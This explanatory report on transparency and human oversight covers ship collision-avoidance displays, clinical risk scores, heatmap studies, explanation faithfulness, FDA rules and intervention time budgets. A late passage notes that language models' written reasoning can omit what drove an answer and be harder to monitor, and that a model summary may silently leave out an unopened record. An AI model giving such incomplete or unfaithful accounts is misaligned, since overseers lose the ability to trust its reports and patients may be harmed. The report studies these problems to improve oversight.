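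The last column helps keep the screen uncluttered. A piece of information probably does not belong on the main display if nobody can name something useful the operator would do in response to it. A list of the 40 readings behind a risk estimate would not help a nurse who has no way to judge how the model combined them.

This procedure covers only the errors the team has thought of. To give operators a chance of catching others, designers also need a general account of what the system should disclose.

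### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published such an account in 2014, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe its three levels, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness:

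- Level 1 is what the system is doing: its current state, goals and plans. A collision-avoidance system might show "turning to starboard to give way to the ferry".
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. The ship turns to starboard because the ferry is approaching head-on and there is shallow water to port.
- Level 3 is what the system expects next, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is. The ship will pass the ferry at a distance of 0.8 miles, give or take 0.2, in 11 minutes.

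The levels are independent, so a designer can show a forecast without the reasoning behind it.

All three levels describe the system's own picture of the situation, which may be false. A system that has lost track of a boat can correctly report that it is holding its course, that it is doing so because no vessel is in the way, and that it expects a clear passage. The operator therefore also needs information about what the picture rests on:

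- mode: whether the system is steering, advising or switched off, and which controls work
- source: which sensor or person supplied each important input
- age: when the system last received it
- limits of use: the conditions for which the developer designed and tested the system, and a warning when the ship or patient falls outside them

Some of this is established practice. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sets standards under which ships' displays should show the source and validity of information. Its *Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation-Related Information on Shipborne Navigational Displays* (2004) also assign red to alarm information, so a designer who uses red for ordinary data weakens it as a signal of danger.

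### A fishing boat disappears from the screen

In a hypothetical case, a cargo ship is sailing at 12 knots on a dark night. Collision-avoidance software steers while the officer of the watch supervises. At 02:10 a small fibreglass fishing boat is 4 miles ahead and 1 mile to the right of the ship's track, crossing towards it at 3 knots. If neither changes course, they will collide at 02:30. The boat does not transmit its position, so the software relies on radar to track it. The software has planned a turn to starboard for 02:18. Then the boat's weak echo disappears among the echoes from the waves.

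One display removes the boat's symbol. The software plans only around vessels it is tracking, so it also cancels the turn. At 02:14 the officer sees a straight track across an empty sea. An officer who remembers the boat might think that it turned away, that the original echo was false, that the software has filtered it out as irrelevant, or that the software has lost it. Only the last calls for urgent action, but the screen looks the same in every case, and the straight track even suggests that the danger has passed. An officer who was at the chart table at 02:10 may not know there was a boat.

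The other display keeps the symbol at the boat's last position, with a broken outline, a line showing its last course and speed, and the words "Lost: last contact 4 minutes ago". The officer can infer that there was a boat, that the software can no longer detect it and that any new plan may ignore it. At 3 knots, the boat will have moved about 0.2 miles towards the ship's track. The officer has until 02:20 to turn while the boat is still 2 miles away, which is enough time to search with binoculars, adjust the radar's filter for wave echoes and slow down.

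Without the course line, the symbol on the second display would sit a mile from the ship's track and look harmless. The symbol also becomes less useful with time. If the boat can do 8 knots, by 02:14 it could be anywhere within half a mile of its last known position, and by 02:30 anywhere within 2.7 miles. A circle that grows at this rate would show the officer where to look and discourage them from steering around the symbol as if the boat were still there.

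The wording of the age matters too. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which software called RoboLeader suggested route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. When it gave a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", participants chose better routes and accepted fewer suggestions uncritically. The benefit disappeared when it added the time of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". Chen and colleagues think the time was ambiguous. "4 min" beside a boat could similarly mean the time since contact or the time to collision, so the label needs the words "last contact".

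Keeping symbols on the display after the radar loses track of an object can clutter it with false ones. Suppose that waves create 30 brief false tracks an hour, and the display keeps each for 10 minutes after losing it. The screen would show an average of five false "lost boats" at a time, and the officer would soon ignore them. If the display keeps only objects that the radar had tracked for at least two minutes, and one false track in ten lasts that long, the average falls to 0.5. But a real boat that the radar tracked for only a minute would then disappear from the screen as soon as the radar lost it. The designer has to choose between these errors, and also has to decide which losses justify a sound, since each sound adds to the number of alerts.

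Existing equipment shows that the second design is practical. Ordinary radar plotting aids already have to mark a lost target and its last tracked position. Raymarine's *Lost SART / MOB / EPIRB targets*, a page from a marine electronics manual, describes how the symbol for a lost distress beacon stays on the screen and triggers an alarm. The user can mark the last known position, delete the symbol, or silence the alarm and keep the symbol. IMO's *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995) also require a plotting aid that does not track every visible target to mark the ones it does track. An officer who sees a radar echo without a symbol can then tell that the machine is not tracking it. Officers cannot make this check on a newer display that shows only the software's symbols, without the raw echoes.

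### Experiments with ship's navigators

Koen van de Merwe tested the effect of transparency on navigators for a doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024). After a review of earlier experiments, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what someone who supervises a collision-avoidance system needs to know. The design is the subject of a 2023 paper by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*. It adds information to a radar screen in three layers:

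| Layer | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next three six-minute steps, the current and next actions, and whether the ship intends to give way |
| Analysis | Which ships pose a risk and in what kind of encounter, where there is room to manoeuvre, and what determined the safe speed |
| Input data | An identifier and initial classification for every target, and the state of the sensors |

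The layers start with the decision because supervisors probably want to know first whether the system can avoid a collision. They can then work backwards to the analysis and the data. Van de Merwe and colleagues expected that showing everything at once would overload supervisors.

In the experiment, which involved 34 navigators, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024), which summarises the thesis, reports that transparency improved awareness, in that people better understood what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next.

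This is good evidence that navigators can use such information when the system works, but weaker evidence that they would catch an error, because the 70 traffic situations the team developed for its experiments left out technical failures and bad weather. The order of the layers would also cause trouble in the fishing boat case, because the state of the sensors appears only in the last layer. An officer who looked only at the decision would see a confident plan. A designer who starts from possible errors would move the "lost" mark to the first layer.

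A second set of simulator experiments, reported in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025), tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and participants tended to make decisions passively. They may have been passive because a clear picture of a finished plan encourages an officer to accept it, but the experiments do not establish this.

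In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and concluded that transparency layers do not consistently improve situation awareness. Explanations improved understanding more reliably than they improved trust. Many of the designs were only concepts or simulations, and little evidence came from ships in service.

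One simulator trial in the review shows how much the available information can change a decision. An operator who had radar data and a camera with a narrow field of view slowed down before turning sharply, which was more cautious and safer than the manoeuvre the same operator had chosen with radar data alone. The operator said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. The trial had only one operator, so it cannot show how often a camera would have this effect.

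### Why favourable attitudes are not enough

Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, asked seafarers what they thought of an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of a simple encounter and a crowded one. They decided what to do on their own, then saw the assistant's decision and how much speed and rudder had contributed to it.

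Most participants found the output easy to understand. They tended to reject statements that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements that they could trust it. Their trust was almost the same in both encounters. In written comments, they worried about faulty sensors, GPS interference, distraction and too much information. Some feared that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves.

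This survey measured attitudes, and it could not have measured how well people catch errors because the assistant was always right. Participants generally said that they had not changed their plans after seeing its advice, but this is weak evidence of independent judgement because their plans mostly agreed with the correct answer already. The survey is more useful as a source of errors to analyse. For example, the comment about faulty sensors leads to a requirement to show when a sensor has stopped working.

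### Does more information overload people?

Most experiments have not found that transparency increases workload, although the usual objection to it is that a busy officer has no time to read more. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments in fields such as military operations, aviation and nuclear power. Only two found that transparency increased workload. In one, participants looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they reported more physical effort, perhaps because there was more text to read. The other experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

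In experiments where people had to accept or reject a machine's proposals, greater transparency often helped them tell good proposals from bad and never made them worse at it. The benefits were less clear when people only watched the machine. None of the 17 experiments concerned ship navigation, and 12 used students or other non-experts, who may react differently from an officer with years of experience.

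The experiments that Chen and colleagues describe show that the effect depends on what the designer adds.

| Task | Information added | Reported workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a robot that carries supplies | Reasons, then forecasts, then uncertainty | No difference | Forecasts improved awareness; uncertainty added nothing |
| Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles | Reasons, then forecasts with uncertainty | No increase | Decisions were best with all the information, and no slower |
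| The same task with a modified display | Forecasts, then uncertainty | No increase | Decisions were best with all the information, but slower |
| Choosing a convoy's route | A reason, then the time of the report | No increase with the reason | The reason helped; the time removed the benefit |

The third result matters most for a ship, because extra seconds that are harmless 20 minutes before a collision may not be harmless two minutes before it. A designer who shows uncertainty on a display should therefore measure how long people take to decide as well as how often they are right.

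Low workload ratings do not rule out overload. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on running a plant. The participants were licensed nuclear operators, according to the 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues. In the first two experiments, they could see what the automation was doing, either next to the pumps and valves it controlled or on detailed displays. In one of these experiments, the automation also announced its actions aloud. The operators responded faster and found the work less demanding.

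In the third experiment, software ran whole procedures and had separate displays. With these displays, operators noticed fewer abnormal readings and made fewer checks, although they reported the same workload as without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that watching both the plant and the software was too much for the operators, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. A hospital or shipping company that only asked its staff how busy they felt would have missed the problem. The results also support putting the "lost" mark on the chart that the officer already uses, so that the officer does not have to watch a second screen.

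### Displays that adapt to the operator

*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) summarises research in which people performed best at moderate workload. Bored operators lost vigilance, and overloaded ones also made more errors. In principle, a display could show a ship's officer more on a quiet night and less in a crowded strait.

Zhang and colleagues propose a design of this kind. It would estimate the operator's state from the condition of the ship's systems, the traffic and weather, and the operator's own behaviour, such as how slowly they respond and how often they have intervened. It would then choose whether to show an overview, reasons, uncertainty, alternative actions or instructions for an emergency takeover. The design is meant to reduce mental load and help people take over in time, but Zhang and colleagues derived it from the literature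 and have not shown that it does so.

Some evidence suggests that different people and situations call for different amounts of information. In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants could see information about both possible routes. When the software gave its reasoning, those who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, showed four experienced marine officers a display that compared a proposed manoeuvre with alternatives. One officer paid little attention to the comparison in a simple encounter because the planned track was clear enough. Another expected it to be useful, and even save time, when several ships were involved. Overall, the officers' answers suggested that the extra text added to their workload. They could pause and rewind the video, so the study does not show how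 they would have coped in real time.

The main argument against automatic adaptation is that the system can misjudge the operator's state. A slow response may mean that an officer is overloaded or bored, which call for opposite changes. A display that hides information from a busy officer can also repeat the fault that removed the fishing boat's symbol. The officer cannot tell whether information is missing because there is nothing to report or because the software has hidden it. A changing layout also gives the officer another mode to keep track of.

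Jose and colleagues suggest that officers could request explanations when they want them, which would avoid having to estimate anyone's state. An officer who doubts a plan can ask for the reasons behind it or for alternative manoeuvres, but one who does not know that the fishing boat is missing has no reason to ask about it. The system should therefore always show the current mode, lost targets, out-of-date readings and any breach of its limits in a fixed place, however busy the operator seems to be.

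## Choosing explanations that help people catch errors

A ship's officer who asks why the software is planning a turn, or a nurse who asks why a patient scored 4, wants an explanation of one particular output. The explanation improves safety if it helps people reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many more correct ones. Greater trust in the system does not show that the explanation works, because people who trust every output more will also accept more wrong ones.

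The table shows why the test has to count wrong outputs separately. It uses invented figures for 1,000 scores on the ward, of which 20 are wrong.

| What the nurses see | Wrong scores rejected | Right scores rejected | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 10 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 30 |
| The score and a persuasive explanation | 6 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 19 |
| The score and a confusing explanation | 14 of 20 | 300 of 980 | 306 |
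| The score and an explanation they can check | 16 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 24 |

The persuasive explanation leads to the fewest wrong decisions because nurses overrule fewer right scores. But they also accept 14 wrong scores instead of 10, and any of these could lead them to miss a patient with sepsis. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy, or asked nurses how much they trusted the system, would choose this explanation. With the checkable explanation, nurses accept only 4 wrong scores, but they reject 15 more scores that were right.

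To apply the test, researchers need to know what people decide with and without the explanation, both when the AI's output is right and when it is wrong. Many studies lack some of this data. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. The survey of seafarers' attitudes had the same gap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians found heatmaps easy to understand and trustworthy. Those ratings do not show whether the clinicians would have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

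### What each kind lets a person check

Explanations differ in which errors they can reveal.

| Kind | What the operator can check | An error it can reveal | An error it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the output | Whether the model used the relevant part | A diagnosis based on a label in the corner of an X-ray | A wrong diagnosis based on the right part |
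| Feature list, which ranks the inputs by their effect | Whether those inputs are correct and relevant | A score based on a miscounted breathing rate | A symptom that nobody entered |
| Similar cases | Whether they really resemble this one | A fishing boat matched with pictures of yachts | A rare type of vessel with misleading lookalikes |
| Confidence figure | Which outputs to examine first | A doubtful output among many | A confident mistake |
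| Written reason | Whether the facts are true and support the output | A reason that cites a fever the patient does not have | A true statement that had nothing to do with the output |
| Link to source data | Whether the output matches the original record | A diagnosis that does not appear in the hospital's letter | A mistake in the letter itself |

SHAP, a common method for producing feature lists, divides the difference between an output and the model's average output among the inputs. Suppose the average risk on a ward is 8 per cent and one patient's is 20 per cent. The list might attribute 9 points of the difference to breathing rate and 4 to age, and subtract 1 for normal blood pressure. A nurse who knows that an assistant counted the breaths for only 15 seconds can see that a recount might change the result. But if the patient has become confused and nobody has entered this, the list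 does not show that it is missing. *Explainable decision support for icebreaker assistance estimation* applies the same approach to ships in ice. If such a list included ice thickness, an officer could compare the figure with the view from the bridge.

Showing people similar cases suits tasks they do by comparison, such as recognising a ship. *Towards Explainable Visual Vessel Recognition* (Karus, 2024) compared two methods using 15,858 images of 137 classes of military vessel. Software can assign a class directly, or it can retrieve the most similar pictures for an operator to compare with the ship in view. Direct classification was slightly more accurate but less flexible. Designers who choose retrieval so that operators can check the result may therefore have to accept a few more model errors, which is worthwhile only if operators catch more errors than retrieval adds.

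Confidence figures help if they match the model's record, so that about nine in ten outputs marked "90 per cent" are right. According to Liu and colleagues, language models often express high confidence whether or not they are correct. A single average can also hide differences in accuracy between conditions. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students used a simulated submarine periscope to identify ships, with an aid that was right on about half of the 96 images. It was right on all 32 images in clear weather, half of the 32 in haze and none of the 32 in fog. A user who knew only the average would have to check every image, but one who knew the effect of the weather could accept the aid's answers in clear weather, ignore them in fog and concentrate on the images in haze. As the title indicates, meaningful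 communication from the aid helped people match their trust to its reliability, while superficial human-like features did not.

A written reason is most useful when the operator can test it. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, by Patton, Wickens and colleagues, describes a simulation in which participants had to find a hostile ship among six. An aid highlighted the likeliest one, and some participants also saw a sentence explaining the choice. Participants often followed the aid, which made them faster and more accurate, although it was sometimes wrong. In a task like this, "it has followed your last two turns" would be a more useful reason than "its behaviour matches a hostile pattern", because the participant could turn again and see whether the ship follows.

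Links to source data require the least interpretation. If Annie's summary of the London patient's hospital visit had linked each diagnosis to a sentence in the hospital's letter, "type 2 diabetes" would have had no sentence to link to. The reviewer had already noticed the mistake, but the missing link would help one who had not.

### A heatmap in the right place

In a hypothetical case, a 64-year-old man with a cough has a chest X-ray. The software reports "pneumonia, 91 per cent" and produces a heatmap highlighting a patch low in the right lung. The radiologist finds a real shadow there, so the heatmap seems to support the diagnosis, but the shadow is a tumour. The man takes antibiotics, and nobody looks for cancer until the cough has lasted another three months.

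The heatmap accurately showed that the patch affected the output more than any other part of the image, but it did not show how the model interpreted the patch. A model that had correctly recognised the tumour would probably have highlighted the same area. The radiologist needed a reason to prefer pneumonia to cancer, which a heatmap cannot provide. An earlier X-ray beside the new one could have helped. If the same shadow had been there four months before, pneumonia would have been a poor explanation, because it would normally have cleared by then.

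Heatmaps can expose a model that relies on the wrong part of an image, so their value depends on how common such errors are. Suppose a model makes 20 wrong diagnoses, 5 based on an irrelevant part of the image and 15 on the right part. Without heatmaps, radiologists catch half of the errors, or 10. With heatmaps, they catch all 5 of the first kind, but seeing the right part highlighted reassures them about the other 15. If they catch 40 per cent of those 15, they catch 11 errors in total. If they catch 20 per cent, they catch 8. Heatmaps therefore increase the number of errors caught only if radiologists still catch more than a third of the 15. The 5 errors that heatmaps expose may also not be the most dangerous ones.

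### What the experiments found

In the randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), a biased model lowered 457 clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. According to The Hospitalist, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The AI's predictions came with image-based explanations for 226 of the clinicians and without them for the other 231. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one.

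Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 points higher with the standard model's predictions and explanations than with no AI. Because the predictions and explanations were provided together, that figure does not show what the explanations added. The biased model is a better test of whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs, and there they did not significantly reduce the harm. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour concluded that developers still have much to do before explanations convey a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand. The experiment does not show whether another kind of explanation would have done better.

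Other research on images has been no more encouraging. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the predictions, and to 88.5 per cent with the heatmaps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 118 people compared three kinds of explanation and preferred counterfactual images, which show how the picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer. However, the participants were not medical experts, and the researchers measured understanding, trust and satisfaction rather than whether people caught errors.

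Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each participant looked at three examinations drawn at random from a set of 21 X-ray examinations of arms, wrists and hands. They first decided on their own whether anything was wrong, then saw a heatmap for each image and decided again. Finally, they saw the AI's verdict of "pathology" or "no pathology", with its confidence as a percentage. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

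| | Correct before any AI | After the heatmap | After the verdict | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, all participants | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong, all participants | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% | −4.8 points |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | −9.6 points |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% | −4.3 points |

When the AI was right, the heatmap made no difference to average accuracy, which rose only after people saw the verdict. Accuracy had already fallen by 3.5 points before the verdict, after people saw the heatmap, in cases where the AI was wrong. In examinations that showed an injury or disease, the heatmap significantly lowered accuracy, and the verdict then raised it above its starting level. The heatmaps in this study did not visibly help people catch errors and may have made them worse at it.

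The AI's confidence percentages were not a reliable guide either. In one examination, it missed an abnormality and reported 99.3 per cent confidence. In another, it correctly found one and reported 83.6 per cent. Someone who checked the less confident answer first would have started with the correct one.

Students reported changing their minds after 32.7 per cent of the verdicts, compared with 19.3 per cent for qualified radiographers. Yet the average trust of both groups fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the study. A hospital that asked students about their trust at the end would have learned that they had become more cautious, but not that wrong advice had lowered their accuracy by nearly 10 points.

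The study has several weaknesses. The 4.8-point fall may be partly chance, because Rainey and colleagues report statistically significant changes only for examinations in which the AI was right and for those with an abnormality. Every participant saw the heatmap before the verdict, so their effects are hard to separate. About 43 per cent of participants used a mobile phone, on which a fine fracture is difficult to see.

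Under the break-even formula, the gain of 13.4 points and the loss of 4.8 mean that the feedback would help until the AI was wrong about 74 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. No group looked at the images again without AI, so some of the gain may have come from the second look. If so, the true break-even is lower.

### When checking is quicker than doing the task again

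An explanation can reduce overreliance when it makes checking an answer much faster than working it out. For example, an officer might take 20 minutes to plan a route through a rocky channel, but only one minute to see whether a proposed route crosses a shoal. Most of the heatmaps in these experiments did not make checking faster in this way. A radiologist still has to read the X-ray to check a diagnosis of pneumonia, even when a heatmap highlights part of the image.

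Ultrasound measurements are a better example. The software marks two points on the image and reports the distance between them, such as the width of a baby's head. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, advises sonographers to check that the marks are on the correct landmarks, that the image shows the correct plane or phase of the heartbeat, and that the value is plausible. If they doubt the placement, they should measure again by hand. The marks fully explain the number, and a trained person can judge them at a glance. Elnaeem recommends this as good practice but does not report how many errors it catches.

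An explanation can help more by saving time than by improving understanding. The nurse who had time to check only 10 of 40 scores spent 2 minutes on each, because she had to open the chart and search for the readings. If each score linked to its readings, with their times and sources, a check might take 30 seconds, and she could check all 40 in the same 20 minutes. Even if the quicker check revealed only 60 per cent of the errors among the scores she checked, instead of 80, the share of all wrong scores caught would rise from 20 to 60 per cent.

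People are also more likely to make a check if it is quick. Suppose that 2 per cent of scores are wrong and that each uncaught error gives the nurse an extra hour of work later. A check that always finds the error then saves an average of 1.2 minutes per score, so a busy nurse would think a 30-second check worthwhile but a 2-minute check a waste of time. This calculation leaves out the harm to the patient, which may justify the longer check. If it does, the hospital has to provide time for it, because the nurse, judging from experience, will think it rarely worth the effort.

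People do not always use the explanations they are given. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, were surprised at how often participants in their online study spent little time on the explanations. A designer can respond by asking for the person's own judgement before the system shows its output. Liu and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a method for supervising trainee doctors, in which the trainee gives a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it before looking at the AI's recommendation. If the recommendation differs from the trainee's diagnosis, the trainee has a reason to check. The trainee also keeps practising a skill that the AI might otherwise erode.

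The radiography study suggests that this protection is partial. All of its participants gave an answer before they saw any AI feedback, and their accuracy still fell when the AI was wrong. It might have fallen further if they had seen the feedback first, but the study had no such group. Asking people for their own answer first also takes time. This suits a diagnosis that a doctor would think about for ten minutes anyway, but a nurse cannot estimate each of 40 scores before seeing it, and an officer with two minutes to avoid a collision should not have to enter an answer first.

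### What explanations cost

Every explanation takes up some of the time it is supposed to save. Spending 15 seconds reading the reason for each of 40 scores would take the nurse 10 minutes, half the time available for checking. The ward could show the full reason only for scores within a point of a threshold, where an error would change the patient's care, but nurses would then catch fewer of the larger errors elsewhere, such as a 2 that should have been a 6.

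At sea, the risk that an explanation will distract an officer depends on when it appears. *Captains don't navigate with a keyboard* (2024) draws on a two-year project to develop an AI navigation aid and concludes that the usual principles for explaining AI apply only to a certain extent when people must decide quickly. An officer planning tomorrow's route has time to read why the software recommends one channel, but reading the same paragraph two minutes before a possible collision would take attention away from the view outside. It may be better to provide such explanations during planning or in a review after the watch.

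Explanations can also do harm by reassuring people. Liu and colleagues report that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is the persuasive explanation from the ward table. A hospital would notice this harm only if it counted the wrong outputs that staff accepted. If an explanation takes time and does not increase the share of serious errors that staff catch, the hospital should remove it from routine use, even if staff like it.

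### Reasons that did not produce the output

An explanation is unfaithful when it gives a reason that did not lead the system to its output. Suppose a model has learned that patients who have their X-rays in bed, with a portable machine, tend to be sicker than those who can go to the radiology department. It rates one patient as high risk because of the portable X-ray. A separate program writes the explanation: "High risk because the breathing rate is 24." The nurse counts 24 breaths in a minute and accepts the rating. The nurse has confirmed a fact that did not affect the rating, and will be misled again when a sicker patient who walked to the radiology department gets a low rating.

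A developer can look for this by changing one input at a time:

1. Copy the patient's data and lower the breathing rate from 24 to 16. If the rating stays high, the stated reason may not be the real one.
2. Restore the breathing rate and change the X-ray from portable to standard. If the rating falls, the type of X-ray mattered, and the explanation left it out.
3. Repeat this for several hundred patients and count how often the stated reason has no effect.

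The test can mislead if two inputs are each enough for a high rating, because removing either one leaves the rating unchanged. The developer then has to change both together, as an accident investigator does with two weaknesses that mask each other. Some changes also produce data that no real patient could have. A nurse does not have the time or access to run these tests, so the hospital needs to ask for the results before it buys the system.

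A faithful explanation does not guarantee that the output is right. The explanation for the ward's score of 4 correctly described how the model had reached it, but one of the readings was wrong. An unfaithful explanation is worse for the person checking, because even a careful check examines reasoning the model did not use.

Language models make this problem harder to see because they can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, and nothing guarantees that the reason matches the calculation behind the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people more to inspect, but this text may omit something that influenced the result. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that OpenAI released in 2026 and considered its most aligned to date. In tests, it was more likely than an earlier model to respect safety restrictions and stay within its authorised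 task. But its written reasoning was harder to monitor. People may therefore be less likely to notice when a model misbehaves, even if it behaves better on average.

A related failure is to leave out something that went wrong. A model might summarize a patient's history without being able to open the allergy record. If the summary does not mention this, a doctor may conclude that the patient has no allergies. Asking the model to explain its summary might not help, because the explanation could leave it out too. Instead, the ordinary software that opens the files can keep its own list of those it could not open and put "allergy record not opened" above the summary. This warning does not depend on what the model writes, and the doctor can act on it immediately.

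### A US exemption that relies on independent review

In the United States, whether some clinical software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a professional can check the reasons for its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the fourth is that the software must be intended to let a healthcare professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

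*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets the criteria. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. An article in National Law Review also lists relevant information about the individual patient, including what is known and unknown.

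Most of these items describe the model in general. They would help a hospital decide whether to buy it, but the nurse on the invented ward could not have learned from them that the 4 depended on a 15-second count. The item on what is known and unknown about the patient comes closest to what a person needs to catch an error. A developer who applied it would mark the breathing rate as uncertain next to the score.

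The exemption's first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so adding a heatmap cannot exempt an X-ray model from regulation. According to another article in National Law Review, the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates when it judges whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. Software for decisions that the FDA might consider time-critical is therefore more likely to count as a device. This could well include a score that determines whether a nurse returns in one hour or six.

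The FDA's attention to urgency fits the evidence, since people need time to review a recommendation. But its criterion covers only whether the software is meant to let professionals review the basis for its recommendations, not how often they do so or how many wrong recommendations they reject when they do. Spillner and colleagues' participants could have studied the explanations but often did not. A hospital that buys exempt software therefore cannot treat the exemption as evidence that its staff will catch errors. Before relying on the software, it should test staff with some wrong recommendations, with and without the explanation.

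## Making sure a supervisor can intervene in time

A supervisor who recognises a wrong output must still act in time to prevent harm. An officer has to turn the ship while there is room, and a nurse has to reach the patient while treatment can still work. A display or an explanation helps only if the person who sees it has the time and the means to respond.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

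Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power: the supervisor can change what the system does, or what follows from it
- epistemic access: the supervisor knows enough about the situation, including that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it
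- self-control: the supervisor can choose that action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive
- fitting intentions: the supervisor wants to reduce the risk

The list omits time, although Leveson includes it among the conditions taken from Rasmussen and it limits the first three. In practice, a hospital or shipping company can ask whether the supervisor can know, can act, has time to do both and has reason to act.

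Each condition can fail while seeming to hold. A supervisor may have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections. Self-control can fail if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, as might happen to someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles.

The last condition is easy to overlook because nearly all nurses and officers want to prevent harm. But a workplace can discourage them from acting, for example if doctors scold nurses for every false alarm or a company questions every unplanned change of speed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses research on work design to add to the four conditions. Designers cannot stop people with conflicting interests from supervising badly, but they can make the role more meaningful and satisfying,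 which should make good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that a supervisor who meets the first three conditions on the list is morally responsible. The nurse on the invented ward lacked epistemic access, so on this view the responsibility lies with the people who chose the display and the schedule.

### A time budget for a ship

Two vessels that are 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots will meet in 6 minutes. Suppose one of them has no crew, and its supervisor on shore must start a turn before the distance falls to 1 mile. The time available is:

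(distance at first warning − distance at which the turn must begin) / closing speed − delays

Without delays, this is 1 mile at 20 knots, or 3 minutes. The supervisor might use it as follows.

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Notice the other vessel | 30 seconds |
| Understand the situation | 60 seconds |
| Decide what to do | 20 seconds |
| Send the command and have the ship respond | 10 seconds |
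| Total | 120 seconds |

That leaves a minute to spare. But if the display runs 90 seconds behind, the other vessel is already 1.5 miles away when the screen shows it at 2 miles. The supervisor then has 90 seconds but needs 120, so the ship starts to turn 30 seconds late, about 0.8 miles from the other vessel.

The supervisor might not realise this. When the turn begins, the screen shows the other vessel about 1.3 miles away, as if there were still a minute to spare. A supervisor who waited for the screen to show 1 mile would turn when the vessel was only half a mile away, 90 seconds before a collision. The display therefore has to show how old its picture is, and an alarm should sound well before the delay uses up the spare minute.

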